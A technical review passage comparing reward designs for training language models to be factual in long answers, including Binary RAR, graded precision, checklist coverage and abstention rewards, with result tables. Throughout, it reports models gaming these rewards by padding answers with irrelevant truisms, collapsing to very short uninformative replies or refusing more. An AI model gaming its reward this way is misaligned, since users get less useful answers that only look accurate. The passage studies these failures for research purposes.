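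A developer who wants to reward abstention only when it is correct has to estimate what the model knows. Wei and colleagues sample 256 answers to each training question and label the question "out-of-knowledge" if none is right. This sets a very low threshold for knowledge, since a question that the model gets right 2 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of counting as known. One variant of their reward gives +1 for abstaining on out-of-knowledge questions and −1 for any other reply to them. If the model later learned the answer to one of these questions, this variant would penalise it for answering correctly.

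*TIAR* (2026) uses the model's current success rate instead. Its credit for abstaining falls from 1 when all attempts fail to 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. If the success rate is p, answering earns 2p − 1 on average and abstaining earns 1 − 2p, so the threshold is still one half. But the expected loss from making the wrong choice between them doubles, and a model that is 90 percent sure now loses 1.6 points by abstaining. On a question the model always gets wrong, abstaining earns as much as a right answer would, so the reward doesn't favor learning the answer. *KARL* (2026) also ties the reward to an estimate of what the model knows, because a fixed ternary reward can make a model abstain too much early in training, before it has had much chance to improve its answers.

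## Training experiments that compare the two rewards on long answers

In theory, a precision reward should encourage models to pad long answers with safe, general statements, and a response-level reward should encourage short answers. Two groups have tested these predictions by training models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained on a graded reward and varied its terms. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the same starting models on Binary RAR and on plain precision, so of the two studies, only theirs compares the rewards directly.

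### A graded reward on Llama-3.1-8B

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues started from the problem that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, can be less accurate on facts than similar models that don't. On six benchmarks of long factual answers, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7 percent, against 55.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the reasoning stage. QwQ-32B had 38.3 percent, against 51.4 percent for Qwen-2.5-32B. The researchers suspect the cause is that developers train reasoning models mostly on mathematics and code and neglect factual accuracy. They wanted to know whether a reward for accuracy could teach a model to reason about facts.

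Their training had three stages:

1. Llama 4 wrote 7,000 questions, modelled on real chatbot requests and on fact-seeking questions. The researchers had first tried to pick factual questions out of WildChat, the collection that Chen, Asai and colleagues used, but the selection was noisy and contained many poor prompts.
2. For 3,000 of the questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote ten answers each, with its reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the most precise answer to each question.
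3. The model then went once through the other 4,000 questions with GRPO, writing four answers to each. That makes about 16,000 scored answers.

The second stage alone raised average precision from 45.0 to 55.9 percent, but it cut the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. The reinforcement learning stage therefore started from a model already more cautious than the original.

The researchers measured precision and supported claims with the original VeriScore. They also had GPT-4o compare each answer with the original Llama model's answer to the same question. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won, so 50 percent means neither model did better overall. The table gives the results for the main model, whose reward combines smoothed precision with the relevance term.

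| Benchmark | Precision, before → after | Supported claims, before → after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 → 79.4 | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 → 70.3 | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 → 79.7 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4 |
| Biography | 25.9 → 47.1 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2 → 54.8 | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1 |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3 → 77.1 | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8 |
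| Average | 45.0 → 68.1 | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4 |

Precision rose by about 20 points or more on every benchmark, and supported claims rose by a reported 23 percent on average. (The six starting figures actually average 24.1, which would make the increase 20 percent.)

The largest gains came on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions that human reviewers had checked. Better recall is unlikely to explain these gains. The trained Llama model has 8 billion parameters and is unlikely to have learned more facts than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. Yet it produced nearly twice as many supported claims per answer as DeepSeek-V3, which made 10.9 in the same evaluation, with a precision of 22.3 percent. The trained model probably chose statements that are easier to confirm. Factory-Hard is also the only benchmark on which GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers. On biographies, the trained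 model was more precise than DeepSeek-V3 (47.1 against 39.8 percent) but made fewer supported claims (14.8 against 24.0), as one would expect from a small model that leaves out facts it hasn't learned.

### What each term of the graded reward changed

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning stage with different terms in the reward. As before, λ is the weight on the detail term and μ is the weight on the relevance term. All results are averages over the six benchmarks.

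| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
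| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding smoothed precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims and raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. But the win rate fell to 43.5 percent. Some of the facts had little to do with the question. For example, the reply about Leon Wildes turned into an account of immigration law. In theory, a precision reward leads to this kind of padding.

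Adding the detail term improved both factual measures but lowered the win rate further, to 36.9 percent. This model has the highest precision in the table and the second-highest number of supported claims, but the lowest win rate, as judged by GPT-4o. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found more general statements in its answers that were true but less relevant.

The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4 percent but lowered precision by 1.6 points and reduced supported claims by one per answer. Some of that recovery follows from how the researchers measured it. The term rewards the model during training when Llama-3.1-8B prefers its answer to the starting model's, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o makes the same choice. Because the judges differ, the model is unlikely to have learned only one judge's quirks, but the two may well share some preferences. No human raters checked the claims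 or the preferences, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues list as a limitation.

With all three terms, a developer can trade relevance for detail. A λ of 0.01 produced 13 percent more supported claims than the main model but lowered precision by one point. A λ of 0.1 produced 88 percent more supported claims than the original model, but GPT-4o chose the original model's answers more than half the time.

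The table also gives a reason to be cautious about single training runs. The model trained with the detail term has higher precision than the model trained on precision alone, 74.5 against 69.7 percent. The detail term can hardly explain this difference directly. Going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only 0.002 points of reward at λ = 0.01, while the gain in smoothed precision adds about 0.05. The precision-only run seems to have stopped short of the best score it could have reached, while the run with the detail term raised precision further.

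The main model may be in a similar position. Its benchmark averages give it a score of about 0.72 on its own reward formula, while the padded model that GPT-4o rated lowest scores about 0.77, because its extra precision outweighs the lost relevance credit. These figures are rough because the benchmarks use different questions and judges from training, but they agree with the earlier calculation that a relevance term worth 0.1 may not offset the gain from padding. They also suggest that a longer run could move the model back towards padding.

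The study also compared GRPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of paired better and worse answers. The researchers chose pairs with the largest gap in precision and lengths within 10 percent of each other, without considering relevance. DPO reached a precision of 67.8 percent, almost the same as the main GRPO model, but its win rate was only 37.8 percent, about 17 points lower. The main GRPO model differed from DPO both in learning from fresh answers and in having a relevance term in its reward. GRPO trained on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5 percent, so about 6 of the 17 points are associated with the change of method and the other 11 with the relevance term.

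### Binary RAR against plain precision

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two reasoning models that had already completed general training. They aimed to remove errors without harming anything else. They used plain precision as the graded reward.

The experiments measured hallucination on biographies and on WildHallucinations, a set of questions about people, places and computing topics, many of them obscure. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim for support in ten short passages about the subject. Ten other benchmarks tested general ability. In two, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model judges open-ended answers for qualities such as relevance and completeness. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and the other seven test knowledge, reasoning and code.

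| | 8B, start | 8B, plain precision | 8B, Binary RAR | 4B, start | 4B, plain precision | 4B, Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, biographies | 76.2 | 51.7 | 45.8 | 81.9 | 61.1 | 46.5 |
| Hallucination rate, WildHallucinations | 47.6 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 50.5 | 32.6 | 28.9 |
| Hallucination rate, average | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 | 66.2 | 46.9 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
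| Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| IFEval | 87.2 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 86.1 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| All ten ability benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 58.2 |

Both rewards removed a large share of the errors. On the 8B model, the average hallucination rate fell by 21.3 points with plain precision and 24.4 with Binary RAR. Nearly all of the difference comes from the biographies, since the two models are only 0.3 points apart on WildHallucinations. On the 4B model, Binary RAR led on both benchmarks, by 9.2 points on average. The published figures have no error bars, so it is unclear how much they would change if the training were repeated.

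The evaluation was closer to plain precision than to Binary RAR. It counted every unsupported claim as an error, as plain precision does, while Binary RAR penalises only contradictions. Chen, Asai and colleagues also used the same instructions to extract claims for the precision reward and for the evaluation. Any advantage from this overlap would have gone to plain precision, which still came second.

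On the 8B model, the two rewards differ more in how they affect the quality of open-ended answers. Plain precision lowered the model's score by 12.5 points on AlpacaEval and 3.8 on Arena-Hard, which together make up more than four fifths of its total loss across the ten benchmarks. Binary RAR lowered each of these two scores by 0.8 points. Mathematics, code and instruction-following scores hardly changed with either reward. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of almost 2 points from chance alone. The 12.5-point drop is far larger than that, while the 0.8-point drop is well within it. On the 4B model, plain precision lowered the score by 3.3 points, so the harm there is much less certain.

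Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the precision-trained model tended to give accurate but irrelevant information and high-level statements that were trivially true. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found the same tendencies in a different model with a different verifier, so this weakness of precision rewards is one of the better-supported results in either paper. In one sample pair of answers, the Binary RAR model gave structured, detailed advice, while the precision-trained model stayed general. In another pair, about American states named after royalty, the original Qwen3-8B made mistakes about Connecticut and Rhode Island. After Binary RAR training, the model avoided those mistakes and added relevant examples.

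The researchers also trained with a language model's overall rating of each answer, from 0 to 10, as the reward. This raised the 8B model's average hallucination rate from 61.9 to 65.4 percent. When they corrected the factual error in one answer, its rating rose by only 0.1. A rating of general quality can discourage irrelevant answers, as in the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but it can't replace the fact-check.

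DPO reduced hallucination less than either factuality reward in this study. With pairs chosen by precision, it lowered the 8B model's average hallucination rate by 8.5 points, to 53.4 percent, and its AlpacaEval score by 1.7 points. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues built their pairs in almost the same way and got as large a precision gain as they did with GRPO, but judged quality fell steeply. In both studies, a graded score harmed quality more where it changed the model more. A fair comparison between rewards would measure how much quality each run had lost by the time it reached a given hallucination rate, but the published tables compare only end points.

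### Fewer claims, about as many true ones

Theory also predicts that a response-level reward will shorten answers, and Binary RAR training did shorten them. The average number of claims in the 8B model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6. Correct claims fell only slightly, from 8.8 to 8.6, while incorrect claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0.

Chen, Asai and colleagues read this as selective filtering, which would require the model to distinguish doubtful statements from reliable ones fairly well. If it had cut claims at random from 30.0 to 13.6, about 4 correct ones would have remained instead of 8.6. But the averages don't prove that the correct claims are the same as before, because a model could replace an exact date with a safe remark about someone's profession and still have 8.6 correct claims. The researchers report that the trained model sometimes responds that it doesn't know a person or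 a fact. Some of the shortening may therefore come from near-refusals on obscure people, while biographies of famous people stayed long, and not from trimming every biography a little.

The reward tolerates claims that the documents don't mention, but many unsupported claims still disappeared, probably because the model can't predict which of its doubtful statements the retrieved passages will address. The reward penalizes an answer with a made-up birthplace whenever a retrieved page gives the real one, so the model does better to drop made-up details in general. Even so, 45.8 percent of the claims in an average biography remained unsupported.

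On AlpacaEval, too, the Binary RAR model wrote shorter answers. The scores in the table are length-controlled, meaning they correct for language-model judges' bias toward longer text. Even without this correction, the win rate barely changed, going from 59.4 to 59.3 percent, so the shorter answers did about as well as the longer ones.

### The strength of the KL penalty

This result depends on the KL penalty. Chen, Asai and colleagues varied its coefficient β and found that at 0.001 the model exploited Binary RAR by writing very short, uninformative answers, which lowered both its hallucination rate and its AlpacaEval score. At 0.003 the answers stayed informative. A response-level reward is therefore also open to reward hacking, though in a different way from precision rewards.

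The main experiments used a β of 0.001 for the 8B model and 0.003 for the 4B model. The 8B model kept its AlpacaEval score at 0.001, even though that value had caused the collapse in the test of β. The researchers most likely ran that test on the 4B model and then chose 0.003 for it. If so, the safe value of β differs between models, and developers would have to search for it again for each new model.

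The choice of β also matters for interpreting the graded reward's results. Chen, Asai and colleagues report one value per model and no separate values for the other rewards. If plain precision used the same values, its largest drop in AlpacaEval score, 23 percent on the 8B model, came under the weak penalty, while the drop under the strong penalty was only 8 percent, on the 4B model. The models also differ in size, so β may not be the reason. But nobody has shown that plain precision would still have hurt the 8B model at a β of 0.003 or 0.01.

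Even with the same β, the KL penalty doesn't restrain the model equally under both rewards. When all eight answers to a prompt get the same score, only the KL penalty acts, pulling the model back towards its starting point. This happens far more often under Binary RAR than under plain precision, so a training step on plain precision probably moves the model further. Separating the effect of the scoring rule from that of this extra movement would require tuning β for each reward or comparing models at the same distance from the start.

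### When training stopped

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained most of their reinforcement learning models for about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 scored answers, but stopped the plain precision run at 1,000 steps to prevent further harm to general ability. The two hallucination rates therefore come from runs of different lengths, and some of Binary RAR's lead may come from the extra training. With more training, plain precision's hallucination rate might have fallen below 40.6 percent, but its AlpacaEval score would probably have dropped further.

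Their stated rule was to stop training if a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, lost more than 10 percent on any ability benchmark. The published results show that this rule did not bind all the models in the same way:

| Model | Largest loss on any ability benchmark, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 8B, Binary RAR | 4% (Arena-Hard) |
| 4B, Binary RAR | 4% (a reasoning benchmark, BBH) |
| 8B, plain precision | 23% (AlpacaEval) |
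| 4B, plain precision | 8% (AlpacaEval) |
| 4B, overall quality rating | 14% (IFEval) |

The 8B model trained on plain precision dropped by more than twice the 10 percent limit on AlpacaEval and by 20 percent on Arena-Hard. Its AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points, so it is over the limit even if the 10 percent means percentage points. Either the researchers applied the rule only to Binary RAR, or they checked so seldom that the model was already far past the limit at the first checkpoint they tested. An earlier checkpoint within the limit would have scored above 42.2 on AlpacaEval and, most likely, had a hallucination rate above 40.6 percent. The headline contrast on the 8B model, 42.2 against 53.9 on AlpacaEval, therefore exaggerates the harm a developer following the rule would have accepted.

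The 4B results don't have this problem, since both models stayed within the limit. The difference in quality is smaller than in the 8B results, and the difference in hallucination is larger. The unequal number of steps matters most here, because a model that was still within its limit at 1,000 steps might have kept improving.

Binary RAR lost no more than 4 percent on any benchmark even though it trained for about twice as many steps as plain precision, so its stability doesn't come from cutting training short. However, the stopping rule used the same benchmarks as the final report, which partly guarantees the conclusion that the model kept its abilities. A stricter design would choose the checkpoint on one set of tasks and report results on another.

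Chen, Asai and colleagues have changed how they describe the comparison. In the abstract of the 2025 NeurIPS version, they wrote that Binary RAR substantially outperformed continuous-reward baselines on hallucination. In the 2026 ICML abstract, they claim an advantage in accuracy only over supervised learning and preference optimization. They now criticise continuous rewards because models exploit them by making fewer or more generic claims. The narrower claim about accuracy better fits the 8B results, in which the two rewards are 3.1 points apart on hallucination and far apart on AlpacaEval. The criticism about fewer claims is odd, though, because Binary RAR itself cut the number of claims in a biography by more than half.

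The 2026 abstract also mentions tests on "multiple widely used models," but it gives figures only for Qwen3-8B, including the same 39.3 percent reduction in long-answer hallucination as in 2025. It therefore adds no numbers to show whether the advantage over plain precision holds outside the Qwen3 family.

### Which of the three choices mattered

Binary RAR and plain precision differ in all three design choices, so Chen, Asai and colleagues trained on three intermediate rewards to find out why Binary RAR works. Each intermediate reward gave a worse balance between hallucination and answer quality than Binary RAR. The researchers concluded that Binary RAR works because it scores the response as a whole and the score is binary.

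The combinations that they trained on leave some gaps:

| A part fails if it is | Verifier judges | Graded | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | Claims | Plain precision: lower AlpacaEval score | No run |
| Contradicted | Claims | Share of claims not contradicted: lower AlpacaEval score | No run |
| Contradicted | Whole answer | Rating from 0 to 10: model exploits the verifier's taste in style | Binary RAR |
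| Unsupported | Whole answer | No run | No run |

The remaining intermediate reward, plain precision with a pass mark of 0.5, does not fill the empty cell in the first row, because an answer can pass with half its claims unsupported. It also still rewards padding. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 20 fails, but adding two truisms brings it to 11 out of 22, and it passes. If every claim had to be supported, the truisms would make no difference. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that this variant was still sensitive to style and still lowered answer quality. This shows that turning a score into zeros and ones doesn't help by itself, but not what happens when every claim has to be supported.

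The full version of that test would be difficult in practice. After training on plain precision, about 40 percent of the 8B model's claims on the two benchmarks were still unsupported. If claims failed independently at that rate, every claim in a 20-claim answer would be supported only about once in 27,000 tries, so the model would almost never receive a reward. The empty cell in the second row would be easier to test, because far more answers have no contradicted claims than have every claim supported.

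The three filled cells in the graded column, together with Binary RAR, support the narrower conclusion that a binary score did better than a rating when a lenient verifier read whole answers. Starting from plain precision, the researchers first relaxed the definition of failure, but the model still produced accurate statements of little relevance. They then had the verifier read the whole answer at once and give a rating, which didn't solve the problem either. Answer quality was preserved only when they replaced the rating with a yes-or-no verdict. The experiments can't show whether a binary score would also do better with a verifier that checks claims.

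Even this last step has more than one explanation. Answers with no errors can receive different ratings, because the instructions allow anything from 8 to 10 for them. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are accurate, and the verifier gives one an 8, six a 9 and one a 10. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the answer with the 10 gets an advantage of +2 and the answer with the 8 gets −2. These advantages are large even though the answers are all accurate. Binary RAR would give all eight answers a 1, so every advantage would be zero. The problem with the rating may therefore be its fine distinctions among good answers more than its partial credit for flawed ones. This could be tested with a rating that gives every error-free answer the same score but still separates answers with one mistake from answers with five.

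Missing evidence may also have contributed. Under plain precision, a true statement counted as a failure if the few saved web pages didn't cover it. A web page is more likely to contain general facts than specific ones, so this alone could have pushed the model towards generalities. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran a new Google search for every claim, which should reduce the problem. Missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding the share of claims not contradicted doesn't penalise claims that lack evidence, and it still lowered the AlpacaEval score.

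### The graded reward that nobody compared

Chen, Asai and colleagues refer to their plain precision baseline as the reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but it lacks the relevance term in the reward that paper recommends. The ablation on Llama had already identified the weakness of precision alone, and adding the relevance term had raised the win rate by 11 points. The term is meant to prevent damage like the fall on AlpacaEval that makes plain precision look so poor beside Binary RAR.

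The two recommended methods had similar overall results. The graded reward with relevance raised Llama's precision by 23.1 points, and Binary RAR lowered Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate by 24.4 points. Neither clearly reduced answer quality, as judged by a language model. These results can't rank the methods, because the starting models, benchmarks, verifiers and judges all differ, but they make it hard to argue that partial credit by itself ruins answers. Binary RAR is simpler, since it kept its AlpacaEval score without a second judge or a weight to tune, though it does need the right β.

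The two methods differ most clearly in how much information the models' answers contain. On biographies, the graded reward raised the number of supported claims from 10.3 to 14.8, while Binary RAR left it almost unchanged at 8.6. The two groups extracted claims in different ways, so only the direction of each change is comparable. These directions match the formulas, since smoothed precision increases slightly with each additional true claim and Binary RAR does not. The July 2026 revision of the Llama study still includes no response-level reward, so neither group has trained the same model on both recommended methods.

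## Training experiments that also reward coverage

A count of true claims doesn't measure whether an answer contains what the question called for, so several groups have trained models with rewards that also include coverage. Wang and colleagues ran the best-controlled of these experiments in *From Refuse to Richness*. For each of two starting models, they kept the prompts, training settings and judges the same and varied only the reward.

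### A checklist for every question

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a list of points that a good answer should cover. GPT-OSS-120B merges the lists and keeps at most 25 points. A point is required if it was required in either draft, and optional otherwise. A judge model then marks each point as covered or missing. The judge has no separate label for a point that the answer gets wrong, so it may mark that point as covered.

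The coverage score C depends mainly on the required points:

C = 0.8 × (required points covered / all required points), if any required point is missing

C = 0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered / all optional points), if none is missing

On a checklist with five required and five optional points, an answer that covers four required points and all the optional ones scores 0.64, while an answer that covers only the five required points scores 0.80. If the checklist has no optional points, the maximum score is 0.80.

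The five rewards combine C with G, the all-or-nothing check for unsupported sentences:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Grounding only | G |
| Grounding with proxies | G + 0.1 × log(1 + F) + 0.1 × R_rel |
| Grounding and checklist | 0.5 × G + 0.5 × C |
| Grounding, checklist and relevance | 0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × R_rel |
| Checklist only | C |

F is the number of supported sentences. The detail term, log(1 + F), and the relevance term, R_rel, come from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but the relevance judge here is told not to focus on factuality. Both terms are general proxies for a full answer, since neither uses a list of what the question requires.

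The training set had 2,000 questions about a supplied document and 2,000 open questions from WildChat. In early runs on a DeepSeek model, the grounding-only reward made answers much shorter within a few steps. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, so the losses reported below occurred even with that penalty in place.

### What the five rewards did

Four benchmarks measured grounding and coverage, and two others tested the models outside the training domain. CL-bench gives the model a short context and scores its answer against a checklist. The creative-writing score is how often a judge prefers the model's text to a fixed baseline model's text.

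| Model and reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, start | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Grounding with proxies | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Grounding and checklist | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Grounding, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
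| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, start | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Grounding only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Grounding with proxies | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Grounding and checklist | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Grounding, checklist and relevance | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Checklist only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 | 9.2% | 5.6% |

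The grounding-only reward nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers on Qwen and more than doubled it on DeepSeek. Coverage fell by about a quarter on Qwen and by more than half on DeepSeek, and both models did worse outside the training domain. The checklist-only reward had the opposite effect. Answers became much longer and covered more, but far fewer were free of unsupported sentences. Checklist scoring on CL-bench may explain some of the improvement on that benchmark, but not the improvement in creative writing on Qwen.

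Only the reward combining grounding, coverage and relevance improved all four quality measures on both models. On Qwen, though, it improved grounding only about 30 percent as much as the grounding-only reward did. With 256 questions per benchmark, a difference as small as 25.8 versus 27.3 percent could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between grounding and coverage comes from the reward rather than the particular model. Their DeepSeek results fit this poorly. Adding the checklist to the grounding term barely reduced that model's grounding and raised coverage above the starting level. The gains came on the two benchmarks that supply a document, where a checklist can encourage the model to use more of the text. On LongFact, coverage fell from 0.22 to 0.18, since the model answers from memory there and a checklist can't supply facts it doesn't know.

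The DeepSeek results for the grounding-only reward and the grounding-with-proxies reward appear to be swapped in either the summary or the detailed results, because the benchmark averages for each reward match the summary figures for the other. Both rewards raised grounding and cut coverage sharply, so the conclusion holds either way.

The more important irregularity is in the biographies written from memory, which account for about 70 percent of the coverage Qwen lost under the grounding-only reward. The starting Qwen model scored 0.39 on these biographies, while all five trained versions scored below 0.05, including the one trained on the checklist alone. The starting DeepSeek model also scored only 0.05. Wang and colleagues may have measured the starting Qwen model under different conditions from the trained versions. On the other three benchmarks, grounding-only training lowered Qwen's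 average coverage only from 0.48 to 0.43, and the reward with general proxies raised it to 0.55. DeepSeek's loss is better established because it occurred on all four benchmarks.

### Adding grounding to coverage or multiplying by it

The combined rewards in the table add G to C, whereas a gated reward multiplies them. Suppose a checklist has ten required points and no optional ones:

| Answer | G | C | Added, 0.5 × G + 0.5 × C | Multiplied, G × C |
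|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight points, no unsupported sentence | 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Eight points, one unsupported sentence | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Two points, no unsupported sentence | 1 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Two points, one unsupported sentence | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 |

Under multiplication, both flawed answers score zero. If every answer in a group has a flaw, GRPO gets no training signal from that group, whereas the added reward is still higher for the fuller answer. This difference matters most on questions where the model rarely writes a flawless answer. However, training with the added reward may make answers longer without making them more accurate.

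Adding the coverage reward can favor fuller answers less than multiplying by it does. Suppose the model can give either the two-point answer, which is certain to pass, or the eight-point answer, which passes with probability q. The eight-point answer has the higher expected reward if q exceeds 0.25 under multiplication, but only if q exceeds 0.52 under addition, because half of the added reward goes to any answer without an unsupported sentence, however little it covers.

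Wang and colleagues write that multiplying the grounding and checklist rewards did as badly outside the training domain as using the grounding reward alone, but their results include no figures for a multiplied reward. Their experiment therefore supports adding a checklist reward to a grounding reward, but doesn't show that adding the two works better than multiplying them.

### Why Binary RAR seemed to lose less

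Binary RAR also scores whole answers as 0 or 1, but Chen, Asai and colleagues found that biographies contained almost as many correct claims after training as before. Nobody has tested why the two studies got different results, but they differ in several ways that could explain it.

The grounding judge fails any factual sentence that no clear excerpt from the document supports, whereas Binary RAR penalises only contradictions. The stricter rule can therefore teach a model to omit true statements that the document does not mention.

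The KL penalty has the most experimental support of the candidates, since Chen, Asai and colleagues found that weakening it led to very short answers. The published settings for *From Refuse to Richness* include no KL coefficient, and the same group had removed the penalty in its 2025 study. If the later runs also lacked the penalty, little besides the short-answer penalty kept the grounding-only model from cutting content.

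The stopping rule may also have contributed. Grounding-only training lowered Qwen's CL-bench score by 29 percent and its creative-writing score by 48 percent. A rule that ended training after a 10 percent loss on any ability benchmark would have stopped this run earlier if its benchmarks had included these two.

The studies also measured different things. No one has scored Binary RAR's answers against a checklist, so the model could have kept the same number of correct claims but lost important ones. Its biographies lost 55 percent of their claims, while Qwen's answers lost 27 percent of their factual sentences under grounding only.

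The results are closer on similar questions than on average. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested answers written from memory, which LongFact also requires. On LongFact, grounding-only training raised Qwen3-4B's share of fully grounded answers from 17 to 33 percent without lowering coverage. Excluding the doubtful biography figures, all of Qwen's net coverage loss came from FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document. But DeepSeek lost more than a third of its coverage on LongFact.

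### Penalising thin answers without a checklist

Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler remedy. They subtracted a penalty of up to 0.2 for low information density from the reward for having every claim supported. They trained Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, for 140 steps. The table shows results for the version in which the verifier also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. The last column is the share of supported claims multiplied by the number of claims.

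| Model and benchmark | Answers with every claim supported | Share of claims supported | Claims per answer | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 47.1% → 79.4% | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
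| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 35.0% → 79.4% | 85.2% → 94.0% | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 1.0% → 10.0% | 19.1% → 27.2% | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 32.0% → 51.5% | 84.7% → 91.2% | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases, but the number of supported claims fell in five of them. The density penalty was evidently too small to prevent this. The exception was Qwen's biographies, but the gain there depended on the training variant. When the verifier ignored the reasoning, the share of fully supported biographies was almost the same, but supported claims fell to 2.7 per answer. A refusal with no claims also counts as fully correct under this measure. The trained Qwen models refused about 30 percent of the biography questions, so refusals could account for up to 30 of the 44 percentage points.

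Two substitutes for the density penalty did no better. One rewarded an answer if a judge found it more informative than the starting model's. This did not increase the number of claims, perhaps because the starting model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the short ones. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the starting model's answer. This made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three benchmarks.

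An appendix to this study contains a rare direct comparison of the two scoring rules. Wang and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing factual term with the share of all claims that were supported, a test the Binary RAR experiments did not include. The graded version did marginally better on the share of correct claims, but had little or no advantage in the share of fully correct answers, especially on biographies. They considered the difference too small to discuss at length and did not discuss the effect on answer length or quality. With the rest of the setup unchanged, the choice of scoring rule seems to have made very little difference to accuracy.

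### A checklist of what the model already knows

A checklist written by stronger models may include facts that the trained model never learned. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* by building the checklist from the model's own answers. They sample eight answers to each question, extract the claims, check them against Wikipedia and keep the important ones that are supported. For Qwen2.5-14B, this leaves about 11 claims per question.

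The factual part of the reward has three terms:

- **Recall** is the share of checklist points that the answer states correctly.
- **Precision** is the number of points stated correctly divided by the number stated correctly or contradicted. Missing points don't count.
- **Truthfulness** is the average score of all the answer's claims from a model trained to recognise true ones. It was right on 83 percent of test claims.

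All three are graded. The full reward also includes a small term for general quality and penalties for bad formatting and excessive length. The main runs had no KL penalty. Because the fact-checking against Wikipedia happened before training, scoring took about 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward based on FActScore.

Li and colleagues varied the weights of the three terms. LongWiki and LongFact are benchmarks for long answers. Recall here is measured as in VeriScore, against a target of 32 or 64 supported claims, not against the checklist.

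| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.614 | 0.685 |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.729 | 0.672 |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.776 | 0.704 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.633 | 0.793 |

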